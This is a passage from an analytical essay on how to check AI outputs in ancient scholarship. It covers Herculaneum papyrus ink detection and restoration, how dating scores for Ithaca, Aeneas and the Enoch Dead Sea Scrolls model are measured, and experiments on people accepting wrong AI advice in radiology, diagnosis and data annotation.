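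Adding readers reduces only some errors. Suppose each papyrologist independently misreads 10% of difficult letters. Even if all the mistaken readers choose the same wrong letter, a majority of nine will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But if the detector's image shows the wrong shape for 2% of those letters, every reader will see the same wrong shape, and adding more readers won't reduce that 2%.

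The notes to the edition show where the reading is still uncertain. In column 10 the papyrologists print *deos*, "fear", but list *theos*, "god", as a possibility. The two words differ only in the first letter, a triangular delta or a round theta. The team also discussed the text with other scholars at a conference in Naples and added some of those scholars' suggestions to the notes.

Some differences are about the meaning of the Greek. The June announcement translated a phrase in column 19 as "strained ourselves to the utmost", where the paper has "instructed/completed". A better image would not show which translation of the verb is right.

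### A restoration on top of detected ink

The papyrologists left many letters unread, and McGovern and colleagues used Apollo Restore to propose readings for some of them. They had compiled the model's training data before the edition appeared, so it could not repeat the editors' text. But the model worked from the typed transcription, not the scan, so its proposals are a second inference that depends on the ink detection.

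The one example discussed in detail is in column 11. In Latin letters, the transcription reads *pros [d]e ta houtōs hekasta po...ōs pephykamen*, which means roughly "for each of these things in this way we are by nature ...". The dots mark letters whose traces are too unclear to read, and the bracketed *d* is a restoration.

| Proposal | Letters between ΠΟ and ΩΣ | Meaning with *pephykamen* | Who suggested it |
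|---|---|---|---|
| *ponērōs* | ΝΗΡ | "we are by nature base" | The editors |
| *poiein hōs* | ΙΕΙΝ | "to do as is in our nature" | The editors; Apollo Restore's second choice |
| *poikilōs* | ΙΚΙΛ | "we are by nature diverse" | Apollo Restore's first choice |

McGovern and colleagues support *poikilōs* by noting that the word and its relatives occur 44 times in 28 Herculaneum papyri. But 23 of those papyri are by Philodemus, an Epicurean of the first century BC. P.Herc. 1667 is probably Stoic and at least a century older, so Philodemus's word choices are weak evidence for its wording.

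They also point out that, earlier in the line, the word *ta* makes the grammar awkward if *poiein* ("to do") follows. The editors mention *to* as an alternative. When McGovern and colleagues gave the model *to*, it returned *poiein hōs*, and the sentence then reads smoothly as "for doing each thing in the way that is in our nature". They looked at the published images and concluded that these strongly support *to*.

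The choice between *ta* and *to* belongs to the first layer because it depends on whether one letter is an alpha or an omicron. A papyrologist can go back to that spot in the scan, check the traced surface and run a separately trained detector, ideally without knowing the proposed restoration. McGovern and colleagues knew which vowel would make the sentence work, and it is easy to see a faint circle when the grammar leads you to expect one.

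The model's output is no evidence about that vowel. Given *ta*, it produced a fluent phrase that fitted what was probably a misreading, and it was people who noticed the awkward grammar. Its later preference for *poiein hōs* depends on the vowel they gave it. If *r* is the chance that *to* is right, and *poiein hōs* has a chance *a* of being right with *to* and *b* with *ta*, its overall chance is:

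*r*·*a* + (1 − *r*)·*b*

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, *poiein hōs* has an 87% chance of being right when the image makes *to* 95% certain. The chance falls to 66% when *to* is only 60% certain, although the model's confidence would be the same in both cases.

Some ink survives between ΠΟ and ΩΣ, so the scan may also help with the restoration itself. *Poiein hōs* and *poikilōs* both need four letters there, and the first and third are iotas in both. Measuring the space will not distinguish them, so a checker should look at the second letter (epsilon or kappa) and the fourth (nu or lambda). *Ponērōs* needs only three letters, but counting letters in a smudge is unreliable, especially when two may be narrow iotas.

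| Part of the line | What it rests on | Can the scan test it? |
|---|---|---|
| *pephykamen* | Letters the papyrologists could read | Yes |
| *ta* or *to* | The shape of one letter | Yes, if its ink is clear enough |
| The letters between ΠΟ and ΩΣ | Unclear traces, grammar and the model | Perhaps, with a better image |
| The *d* in *[d]e* | Normal Greek usage | No, because the papyrus is lost |

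McGovern and colleagues say that Apollo Restore made many other suggestions for this roll and that they plan to publish these separately. One chosen example does not show how often such suggestions are right. For now, *poiein hōs* seems the best of the three proposals, mainly because it best fits the grammar and the reported shape of the vowel.

### What better scans, fragments and copies could confirm

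Rescanning is the most direct way to settle column 11. Angelotti and colleagues scanned part of P.Herc. 1667 again with voxels of 1.1 thousandths of a millimetre and could then read some previously illegible passages. They consider this resolution impractical for whole scrolls at present, but a team could rescan a few disputed lines with it. They also trained the detector for the finer scan with pseudo-labels, so whoever labels those lines should not know which word the editors hope to find.

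Opened fragments could show how often the detector is wrong. In the 1980s, conservators removed ten fragments from the outside of P.Herc. 1667. Scholars could not read continuous text on them because layers overlapped, but some isolated letters were visible. The fragments come from an earlier part of the book, so they cannot confirm anything in column 11, but they would allow a test on this roll's own ink. Researchers could scan a fragment, run the detector without training it on that fragment, and compare the result with an infrared photograph. They could then count the false and missing strokes, which they could not do with the held-out column.

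Where the papyrus is lost, scholars could check suggested text only against another copy or an ancient quotation. Angelotti and colleagues report that the works identified so far at Herculaneum have no parallel in any other source. One of the sealed rolls may contain a second copy of the treatise in P.Herc. 1667, but without a title or author's name to go by, scholars would have to recognise it from its wording.

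Specialists can safely restore some lost letters without a second copy of the text. In another sealed roll, P.Herc. 139, the team read the title as Philodemus, *On Gods*, Book 8. Three letters in the middle of the author's name are missing, and the detected strokes are broad and broken. But Philodemus is by far the best-attested philosopher in this library, and phrases elsewhere in the roll, such as "without providence", suit a book about gods.

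## Dating manuscripts and inscriptions

Most ancient inscriptions and manuscripts carry no date. Historians estimate one from the wording, the letter shapes, the people named and the place where the object was found, and they usually give a range of years. Researchers generally score a model's date against that range, so the score measures how well the model agrees with historians. A few objects allow a better check because they name the year's magistrate or contain material that can be radiocarbon dated.

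### What an error of 13 years means

Ithaca assigns a probability to each of the 160 decades between 800 BC and AD 800. To score it, Assael and colleagues take the average of those dates, weighted by probability. The error is zero if this average falls within the historians' date range, and otherwise it is the number of years to the nearer end of the range.

| Historians' range | Average of the model's dates | Scored error | Distance from the true date, if the range is right |
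|---|---|---|---|
| 414–413 BC | 413 BC | 0 years | 0–1 years |
| 414–413 BC | 400 BC | 13 years | 13–14 years |
| 300–250 BC | 273 BC | 0 years | 0–27 years |
| 300–250 BC | 240 BC | 10 years | 10–60 years |

The first and third rows are Ithaca's results for an Athenian inscription about the expedition to Sicily and for an inscription from Delos. The other two rows are invented. Both of Ithaca's results score zero, but its date for the Athenian inscription can be off by at most one year, and its date for the Delos inscription by up to 27.

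Google DeepMind reports that Aeneas dates texts to within 13 years of historians' ranges. That figure doesn't include the uncertainty within each range or any mistake in the range itself. If every year in a range is equally likely to be the true date, a prediction at the midpoint is wrong by a quarter of the range's width on average. A model that always predicted the midpoint of century-wide ranges would therefore have a perfect score and still be wrong by about 25 years on average.

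Results can also be very uneven in ways an average doesn't show. Ithaca's average error is 29.3 years, but its median error is three years. Half of its errors are therefore three years or less, and the other half must average more than 55 years. A historian who sees only the median would trust a single prediction too much.

For comparison, five annotators who dated inscriptions using only the personal names in them were off by an average of 144.4 years. This is a useful baseline, but an epigrapher would also use the rest of the text and the stone.

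Dating scores from different collections are hard to compare because the date ranges differ in width. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* tests dating on Greek papyri, 43% of which are dated to the exact year. A model can rarely achieve zero error on those, but it could often do so on a collection with wide date ranges.

### An altar with its date carved on it

One of the showcase examples for Aeneas is an undamaged altar from Mainz. Its last lines date it to the Ides of July in the year when Gentianus and Bassus were consuls (15 July AD 211). Aeneas's average date was AD 214. Ninth Legion's blog post *The emperor's new clothes* (2025) objects that any student who looked the altar up in an online database would have done better.

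The post quotes the developers' defence that 214 is well within the ten-year range on which they trained the model. This is partly fair, because a model that assigned all its probability to the decade 210–219 would produce an average of 214 or 215. An error of three years may therefore be no more than rounding.

The critic is right that nobody needs a model to date this altar, but the altar is useful for testing one because the consuls' names give its year without relying on a historian's sense of style. Researchers would have to hide those names for the test to be fair, since a model could easily learn which consuls go with which decade. They could then score the model on many such stones and measure how far its estimates are from the true year rather than from a range.

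If the altar's last lines had broken off, the best evidence for its date might have been the first parallel that Aeneas retrieved, another altar from Mainz. A soldier of the same rank dedicated it to the same goddesses, and it names the consuls of AD 197. A historian can read that date on the stone and argue from it, but cannot do this with an average of 214.

### The Athenian decrees and the worn name

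The best-known test of Ithaca's dating concerns the disputed Athenian decrees that historians had dated to 446/5 BC or earlier under the three-bar sigma rule. Assael and colleagues removed these decrees from Ithaca's data, trained it on the remaining inscriptions and then used it to date the decrees. Its predictions differed from the later dates that recent historians prefer by an average of five years, while the traditional dates, which were the labels in the collection, differed by 27 years. The table shows the two decrees that Assael and colleagues discuss in most detail.

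| Decree | Traditional date | Revised date | Ithaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath of loyalty from the city of Chalcis | 446/5 BC | 424/3 BC | 420 BC |
| Kleinias's decree on collecting tribute | 448/7 BC | 425/4 BC | 424 BC |

Assael and colleagues call the revised dates "ground truths", but most of them are historians' proposals. The Egesta decree is an exception because it names the archon, the magistrate after whom the Athenians named the year. Someone later used the stone as a threshold, which wore down the name, and only its last two letters, *-on*, are certain.

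The two main candidates were Habron, archon in 458/7, and Antiphon, archon in 418/7. In *Athens' Alliance with Egesta in the Year of Antiphon*, Chambers, Gallucci and Spanos (1990) concentrated on the two worn letters before *-on*, which had to be beta and rho if the name was Habron, or iota and phi if it was Antiphon.

Chambers and colleagues first measured the spacing between letters. The mason had placed the letters on a grid, but a broad letter such as beta fills more of its square than a thin iota. The distance from an iota to the third letter after it was normally about 4.0 cm, while the same distance from the left edge of a broad letter was about 4.5 cm. In the archon's name it was 4.09 cm, which is close to the spacing for an iota and so suits Antiphon.

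They then photographed the stone under many kinds of light and increased the contrast by computer. They also shone a laser through the marble from behind, reasoning that the chisel had disturbed the crystals below the surface. A rounded shape appeared, which they thought could be a phi but not a rho.

I think the measurements are the stronger evidence, because anyone with access to the stone can repeat them without deciding what a blurred shape resembles. But they depend on the worn vertical stroke being part of a letter, and some earlier epigraphers had dismissed it as a scratch.

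The epigrapher A. S. Henry raised that possibility again and disputed the imaging. At the conference where Chambers and colleagues presented their work, he suggested that chisel blows could distort the crystals in fragile marble, so the laser would show a deformed letter. They replied that this stone is a denser Attic marble.

Eyland (2004), in *Inscription IG I3 11*, follows the argument through the next few years. Henry also pointed out that letter spacing varies. Eyland thinks Henry was right to criticise the team's statistics, but notes that he offered no statistical analysis of his own. Eyland accepts the reading Antiphon and the date of 418/7, but calls for new experiments because both sides kept arguing over the same data.

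So Assael and colleagues' description of the later date as "confirmed" is slightly too strong. *IG I(3) 11* (2008), a catalogue entry from the Center for Epigraphical and Palaeographical Studies, still gives both 458/7 and 418/7. But the name is the right kind of evidence because it fixes the year directly, without relying on judgments about the decree's style or Athenian policy.

If Antiphon is the archon, the mason was still carving three-bar sigmas nearly 30 years after they had supposedly disappeared, and one clear exception is enough to refute a rule that allows none. But some of the other decrees could still be as early as the rule implied, so historians have to argue for each date separately.

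### How independent is Ithaca's agreement?

Ithaca works from typed transcriptions, which do not distinguish the three-bar sigma from the four-bar form that replaced it, so it cannot apply the old rule directly. Some inscriptions left in its training data may still have early dates based on the rule, but those would pull its predictions towards the traditional dates. This makes its later predictions more impressive.

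Ithaca is less independent of the historians who proposed the revised dates. Harold Mattingly, the main critic of the rule, argued partly from wording. The Egesta decree contains the phrase "at the customary time", which also appears in a decree from shortly before 420 BC, and Mattingly doubted that the phrase had been in use for long. Ithaca makes the same kind of comparison more systematically, across tens of thousands of texts, but it isn't using a new kind of evidence. Historians also dated many of those texts partly by their wording.

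Ithaca's average date for the disputed decrees was 421 BC, and it put none of them earlier than 433. Someone who dated every decree to 421 BC would be within about four years of the revised dates for the Chalcis, Kleinias and Egesta decrees. Ithaca's average error of five years is therefore good evidence that it puts the group in roughly the right period, according to the revised chronology, but not that it can date each decree within that period.

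Even the strength of the evidence about the group depends on how often Ithaca misdates early decrees. Suppose it assigns 90% of decrees from the 420s to that decade, but also 30% of decrees from the 440s. If the two dates were equally likely beforehand, a prediction in the 420s would raise the chance of the later date to 75%. If Ithaca misdated 80% of the early decrees in this way, the chance would rise to only 53%.

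Researchers could measure this by leaving Athenian decrees securely dated to the 450s and 440s out of Ithaca's training data and running the same test on them. If Ithaca dated those correctly, its result for the disputed decrees would be much more persuasive. Their dates should not count as independent evidence, however, because a single bias in the model could shift them all by the same amount.

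### Two peaks for Augustus

Google DeepMind also ran Aeneas on the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, the emperor Augustus's (died AD 14) account of his own achievements. According to Language Log's *AI for reconstructing degraded Latin text*, the text is on the walls of a temple in Ankara, and historians disagree about whether it was created during his lifetime.

Aeneas produced a distribution of possible dates for a famous Latin inscription, with a small peak at 10–1 BC and a larger one at AD 10–20. Google DeepMind presents this as a quantitative picture of the debate, since the peaks match the two main hypotheses. Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* explains that the text resembles other Roman texts from both periods.

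Aeneas would probably produce both an earlier and a later peak whether or not Augustus wrote an earlier draft. It relied partly on official titles and on the monuments that Augustus mentions, and an old man writing about his whole career in AD 14 would mention titles and monuments from decades earlier. The later peak is larger, which may be slight evidence for the later date. To know how much weight to give it, historians would need to know how often Aeneas's larger peak is right for texts with secure dates.

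The usual score uses the average date, so it would hide the disagreement. If Aeneas gave 30% of the probability to 5 BC and 70% to AD 15, the average would be about AD 9, in the gap between the two peaks. Showing the whole distribution is much better, though it does not settle the question.

The wording alone cannot show when someone carved a particular copy. If a mason had copied the same text onto a wall 50 years later, Aeneas would have given that copy the same date.

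Software can date some texts from evidence they contain, without relying on historians' opinions. Babylonian astronomers kept diaries of what they saw in the sky, and anyone can calculate when the moon and planets were in the recorded positions. *Automated, auditable dating of the Babylonian Astronomical Diaries with language models* (2026) describes a system that compares the diaries with these calculations. It gives a single year for only 10 of 417 dated records and ranked candidate years for the rest, with the evidence for each. A specialist can check any of these by repeating the calculation, though a misread sign on the tablet would still lead to a wrong year.

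### Enoch and the Dead Sea Scrolls

The Dead Sea Scrolls are about 1,000 Jewish manuscripts, mostly in Hebrew or Aramaic, from caves near the Dead Sea. Hardly any contain a date, so palaeographers have usually dated them by their handwriting. Frank Moore Cross published the best-known version of this dating scheme in 1961. The scheme is based on manuscripts of known date, but almost all of these come from the beginning or end of the period it covers.

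Popović, Dhali and colleagues tried to fill that gap in *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis* (2025). They sampled 30 manuscripts, obtained 27 valid radiocarbon dates and used 24 of the manuscripts to train a model called Enoch. They did not train it on palaeographers' dates, which they considered too uncertain, so Enoch's training data is more independent of specialists' judgement than Ithaca's.

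A neural network first separates the ink from the parchment in photographs, so that its texture does not affect the result. Software then measures the curves along the edges of the ink and counts how often certain letter shapes occur. It reduces these measurements to 20 numbers, and a regression finds the weights that best convert them into a date.

With 20 numbers and only 24 manuscripts, an ordinary regression could fit the training dates almost perfectly and still date new scrolls badly. Popović and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

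Researchers trained Enoch on 62 of the 75 images of the 24 manuscripts and tested it on the other 13. Its predictions overlapped with the radiocarbon results by 85%. This is a fairly easy test because Enoch had been trained on other images of the same manuscripts. This problem is called manuscript-level leakage, and *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) examines how it affects test results.

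Popović and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they left out one manuscript at a time and dated it with a model trained on the others. They report that Enoch's estimates differed from the radiocarbon dates by an average of 30.7 years, or 27.9 if small secondary peaks are ignored. If scrolls were spread evenly over the five centuries that Enoch covers, always guessing the midpoint would give an average error of 125 years, so Enoch has clearly learned something about how the handwriting changed.

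The 30-year figure is the distance between Enoch's dates and the radiocarbon dates, which are themselves ranges. Popović and colleagues also write that Enoch gives more precise dates than radiocarbon between 300 and 50 BC. Part of that difference comes from comparing a 68% range for Enoch with a 95% range for radiocarbon. For a bell-shaped distribution, a 68% range is about half as wide as a 95% range, even if the two methods are equally precise.

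### What the 79% measures

Popović and colleagues then ran Enoch on 135 scrolls that had no radiocarbon date in the study. Palaeographers on the team judged 107 of the predictions (79%) realistic, 13 too old and 11 too young, and could not decide about the other four.

News reports made this result sound stronger than it was. Tercatin (2025), in *New study revolutionizes Dead Sea Scrolls dating, might rewrite Israel's history*, wrote that palaeographers had found Enoch's dates to be 79% accurate. Live Science's *AI analysis suggests Dead Sea Scrolls are older than scientists thought* reported that Enoch agreed with scholars' estimates 79% of the time. Even a former member of the project describes the figure as agreement with traditional datings in Old Testament Textual Criticism's *Radiocarbon Dating, AI, and Paleography* (2025).

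The palaeographers could judge only whether Enoch's dates were plausible, because nobody knows the true dates. They were also co-authors, and they saw each date before judging it. Their own radiocarbon results pointed to dates older than the traditional ones, so they had good reason to accept older dates from Enoch. The near balance between "too old" and "too young" judgements is therefore only weak evidence that Enoch has no bias towards early dates.

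Popović and colleagues argue that chance cannot explain why palaeographers judged 79% of Enoch's dates realistic, because a random guess would land in the right 25-year period only 5% of the time. But a palaeographer might call any date within a century realistic, so random guesses would be accepted far more than 5% of the time. A fairer test would mix Enoch's dates with dates swapped between scrolls and ask outside palaeographers to judge them all without knowing which dates were swapped. The 79% would be impressive if they accepted 20% of the swapped dates, but not if they accepted 60%.

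### What radiocarbon can date

A living animal takes in carbon, including a little radioactive carbon-14. After it dies, the carbon-14 decays, and half is gone after about 5,730 years. The amount left in parchment therefore shows roughly how long ago the animal died. Laboratories convert the measurement into calendar years with a calibration curve, which researchers built largely from tree rings of known age.

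| Question about a scroll | What radiocarbon can show |
|---|---|
| When did the animal die? | A range of years, often several decades wide |
| When did the scribe write on the skin? | Not before the animal died, though possibly long after |
| When did the author compose the text? | Not after the scribe wrote this copy |

Scribes probably used most skins fairly soon after they were prepared, so a skin's date is usually a good guide to the date of writing. But radiocarbon dating alone cannot rule out that a particular skin was stored for 30 years before use.

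Because the calibration curve wiggles, one measurement can match two separate periods. When that happened, Popović and colleagues used palaeography to decide which period to accept, and trained Enoch on that period. This is reasonable, but it makes some of the dates partly dependent on palaeography. If the team usually kept the period closer to the traditional date, the dates that still came out older are more striking.

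Contamination is another risk. In the twentieth century, scholars put castor oil on some scrolls to make them easier to read. If 1% of the carbon in a sample came from modern oil, a scroll of this age would look about 25 years too young. Popović and colleagues cleaned their samples with solvents and tested for leftover fats. Elisabetta Boaretto, who heads a radiocarbon laboratory at the Weizmann Institute and advised on the sampling, told Tercatin that each scroll has been through different conditions and there is too little material to try several cleaning methods on each.

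### The argument over the Daniel scroll

The most disputed result is for 4Q114, a manuscript with chapters 8–11 of the Book of Daniel. Its radiocarbon range is 230–160 BC, but a copy cannot be older than its text. Most scholars think the author finished these chapters in the 160s because they refer to the desecration of the Jerusalem Temple in 167 BC.

The range of 230–160 BC comes from radiocarbon dating, not from a prediction by Enoch. But Christopher Rollston of George Washington University, quoted in Bible History Daily's *Can AI Date the Dead Sea Scrolls?*, said that this is the one case where scholars can really fact-check Enoch, and that its dates are "much too high". If the radiocarbon range is wrong, the error lies in the measurement, the calibration or the choice between peaks. Such an error could matter more than one bad prediction, because Enoch is trained on the radiocarbon dates.

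PaleoJudaica's *More on AI Enoch's dating of the DSS* (2025) replies that the range includes the accepted date, though only at its late end. If the probability were spread evenly over the range, about a tenth of it would fall after 167 BC. With 27 radiocarbon dates, two or three of the true dates should fall in the last tenth of their ranges by chance, so this result alone is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

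In *New Radiocarbon Analysis of the Dead Sea Scrolls*, Nongbri (2025) counts 26 valid results, nine of which do not overlap at all with the traditional palaeographic dates. Most of the radiocarbon ranges are earlier. Nongbri thinks part of the problem is that Cross's palaeographic scheme assigns some handwriting to periods as short as 30 years, less than the working life of some scribes. Ranges of a century would overlap with the radiocarbon dates more often.

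Torleif Elgvin, a scrolls scholar commenting on Nongbri's post, draws the opposite conclusion. He considers 230–160 BC impossible for 4Q114, which he says is not the author's own copy. He suspects that radiocarbon dates from the region are generally too early, and cites as a warning an early Quran manuscript for which laboratories obtained conflicting dates.

Nongbri answers that the new study used a newer calibration curve, which partly corrects for the regional difference. The measurements for the Quran manuscript were up to 92 years apart, while the three for 4Q114 were within 24 years of one another. This agreement makes a random laboratory error unlikely, but it does not rule out an error that shifts all three results together, such as a calibration that is wrong for this region or the same contaminant left in every sample after cleaning.

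Radiocarbon dating of manuscripts that carry a written date could show whether radiocarbon or palaeography is wrong. But these manuscripts come from the fifth and fourth centuries BC and the second century AD, and the dispute is mostly about the period in between.

Enoch's estimate for 11Q5, a scroll of psalms, also needs checking. It extends past AD 100, but many historians think people hid the scrolls in the caves before the summer of AD 68. Popović and colleagues chose not to apply that limit, partly because the radiocarbon result for 11Q5 also allows a late date. Either the limit is wrong for this scroll or both methods date it too late.

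Yonatan Adler of Ariel University told Bible History Daily that conflict with what scholars have always thought is not a good reason to reject the results. He is right about conflict with the traditional palaeographic dates, because those dates are themselves in question. His argument is weaker against the objection about Daniel, which rests on historical events rather than handwriting.

The scroll 4QDanielc, dated to 230–160 BC, shows only that the text existed by then. The date fits an author in the 160s if the skin is from the end of the range, but it fits an author in the sixth century BC equally well, so it can't be used to choose between them. Some readers have still used the scroll to argue for a much earlier author. PaleoJudaica's *Still more on the AI redating of 4QDanielc* (2026) quotes a magazine article that cites the new date as support for "Biblical apologetics".

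4Q109, a copy of Ecclesiastes, has no radiocarbon date. Popović and colleagues say the scroll comes from the time of the book's presumed author because Enoch dated it to the third century BC. Palaeographers had dated it to the second. Enoch's prediction is weak evidence for the claim, since its average error on test manuscripts was about 30 years and the team's own palaeographers accepted only four in five of its predictions. A laboratory could test the claim by radiocarbon dating a tiny piece of the parchment, if the Israel Antiquities Authority decides that the answer is worth the damage.

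## How often people accept wrong AI advice: evidence from medicine and annotation

Some of the Enoch dates that palaeographers judged realistic are probably wrong, but nobody can count them. Medical researchers can count how often doctors accept wrong advice by giving them wrong suggestions about cases whose answers the researchers know. These experiments measure *d*, the share of wrong suggestions that a checker corrects, which was not measured in the trials with historians.

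### Radiologists and a simulated AI system

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category from BI-RADS, a standard system for classifying breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

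| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong (*d*) | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column combines the other two, with 70% of the suggestions right. Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the mammograms would have been wrong 30% of the time. Only the very experienced group did better, by about one percentage point. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

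The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment did not measure how accurately they read mammograms alone. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest, though that is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20%.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that real systems make far fewer errors than the experiment included, and that no patient depended on the answers. The lack of risk to patients may have made the radiologists less careful than usual. Frequent errors should have made them more suspicious, so the low values of *d* are more striking. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic.

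People defer to human experts as well as to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount under either label. A wrong restoration by a respected editor might mislead an epigrapher as easily as one by Ithaca.

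A system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so this result too is evidence that the weakness exists, but not of how large it is in practice. An archaeologist who looks only briefly at ground that a detector left unmarked faces the same risk.

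These findings do not show that AI support does more harm than good overall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it.

### Physicians and language models

A language model usually gives reasons for its answer, which may make a wrong answer more convincing. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

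Physicians given error-free recommendations got the main diagnosis right 90.5% of the time. Those given flawed recommendations in three of six cases averaged 76.1% across all six. If this second group also scored 90.5% on the three cases without errors, they scored about 62% on the three with errors, a drop of 29 percentage points.

Even that may understate the effect on those who read the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, the drop among those who did consult it was about 41 points. The course clearly did not make the physicians immune to the errors. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

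In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites sources for its answers. The errors in this experiment were ones CORA made itself. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

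Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The published counts also make it possible to work out what they did with CORA's advice:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |

So *d* was 34% (31 of 92), and *f*, the share of right suggestions for which the physicians' final answer was wrong, was about 10%. The physicians accepted too many wrong suggestions and too few right ones. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so they would have done better still by copying its answer every time.

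The most relevant result for historians is that physicians gave up correct answers more often when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

These numbers are small, and physicians who were already inclined to believe CORA may have judged its sources more generously. The physicians also had good reason to take the sources seriously, even though doing so sometimes misled them. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others.

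Showing the model's reasoning may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians often failed to improve on their first diagnosis, or did worse, after seeing a biased response from a model. Seeing the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce the effect, although the estimate is very imprecise. The physicians also tended to rate these responses neutrally or negatively, so people may be misled even by answers they don't rate highly.

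The way AI advice is presented can make some difference. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who saw accuracy ratings beside the AI's recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not.

Some evidence from ordinary practice is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and those of physicians who did not, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. But comparing notes might not reveal that a physician had occasionally accepted a wrong assessment and written it up in their own words.

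### Checking a number against a table

Historians who check transcriptions have an easier task than a physician making a diagnosis, because they can compare the output with the page. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a similar task with 2,784 paid online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports and decided whether the carbon emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, with errors like those that language models make.

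They randomly varied three conditions:

- Some workers who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, while others only had to mark it as wrong.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the workers could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Workers who had to supply a correction accepted more of the wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis.

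An epigrapher who wants to replace a restoration rather than leave the gap blank may have much more of this extra work to do, because finding a better restoration can take days.

Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. People who had just seen three errors in a row were no better at catching the next one. This casts some doubt on how much the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment mattered.

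The workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

That trade was worthwhile in a task where four of the seven scored figures were wrong, but it might not be elsewhere. Suppose a sceptic catches an extra 10% of wrong suggestions and rejects an extra 5% of right ones. The sceptic's accuracy is 3.6 percentage points higher if four in seven suggestions are wrong, but 3.5 points lower if only one in ten is wrong.

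How many errors the workers caught depended heavily on the type:

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules for what to count | 31% |

Nearly one in five of the workers missed a wrong digit even though they could see the table and the suggested figure on the same screen. A checker who catches 82% of errors and finds none in 300 random lines of a transcription can rule out only error rates above 1.2%, while one who catches 31% can rule out only rates above 3.2%.

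The 31% is partly due to the workers' lack of specialist knowledge. In another table, the suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the accounting rules, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many of these mistakes the suggestions caused.

### Why people miss rare errors

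In the experiments with planted errors, 30–57% of the suggestions were wrong. A good transcription has far fewer errors, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

One reason is that they require stronger evidence before they object. Suppose we score how suspicious each suggestion looks to the checker. Right suggestions score 0 on average and wrong ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Because the two groups overlap, the checker has to choose a cutoff and reject everything above it.

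For bell-shaped distributions, a score of *x* is e^(2*x* − 2) times as likely to come from a wrong suggestion as from a right one. If a share *r* of suggestions are wrong, the odds that any one of them is right are (1 − *r*)/*r* before the checker looks. The checker makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting a suggestion only when the evidence outweighs those odds, which puts the cutoff at:

*x* = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *r*)/*r*)

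| Share of suggestions wrong | Best cutoff | Wrong suggestions caught | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The checker is equally skilled and attentive in all three rows, so the share of errors caught falls from 84% to 10% only because the cutoff moves. Real people may not adjust this much, but the table shows how much an experiment with many planted errors could overstate *d*.

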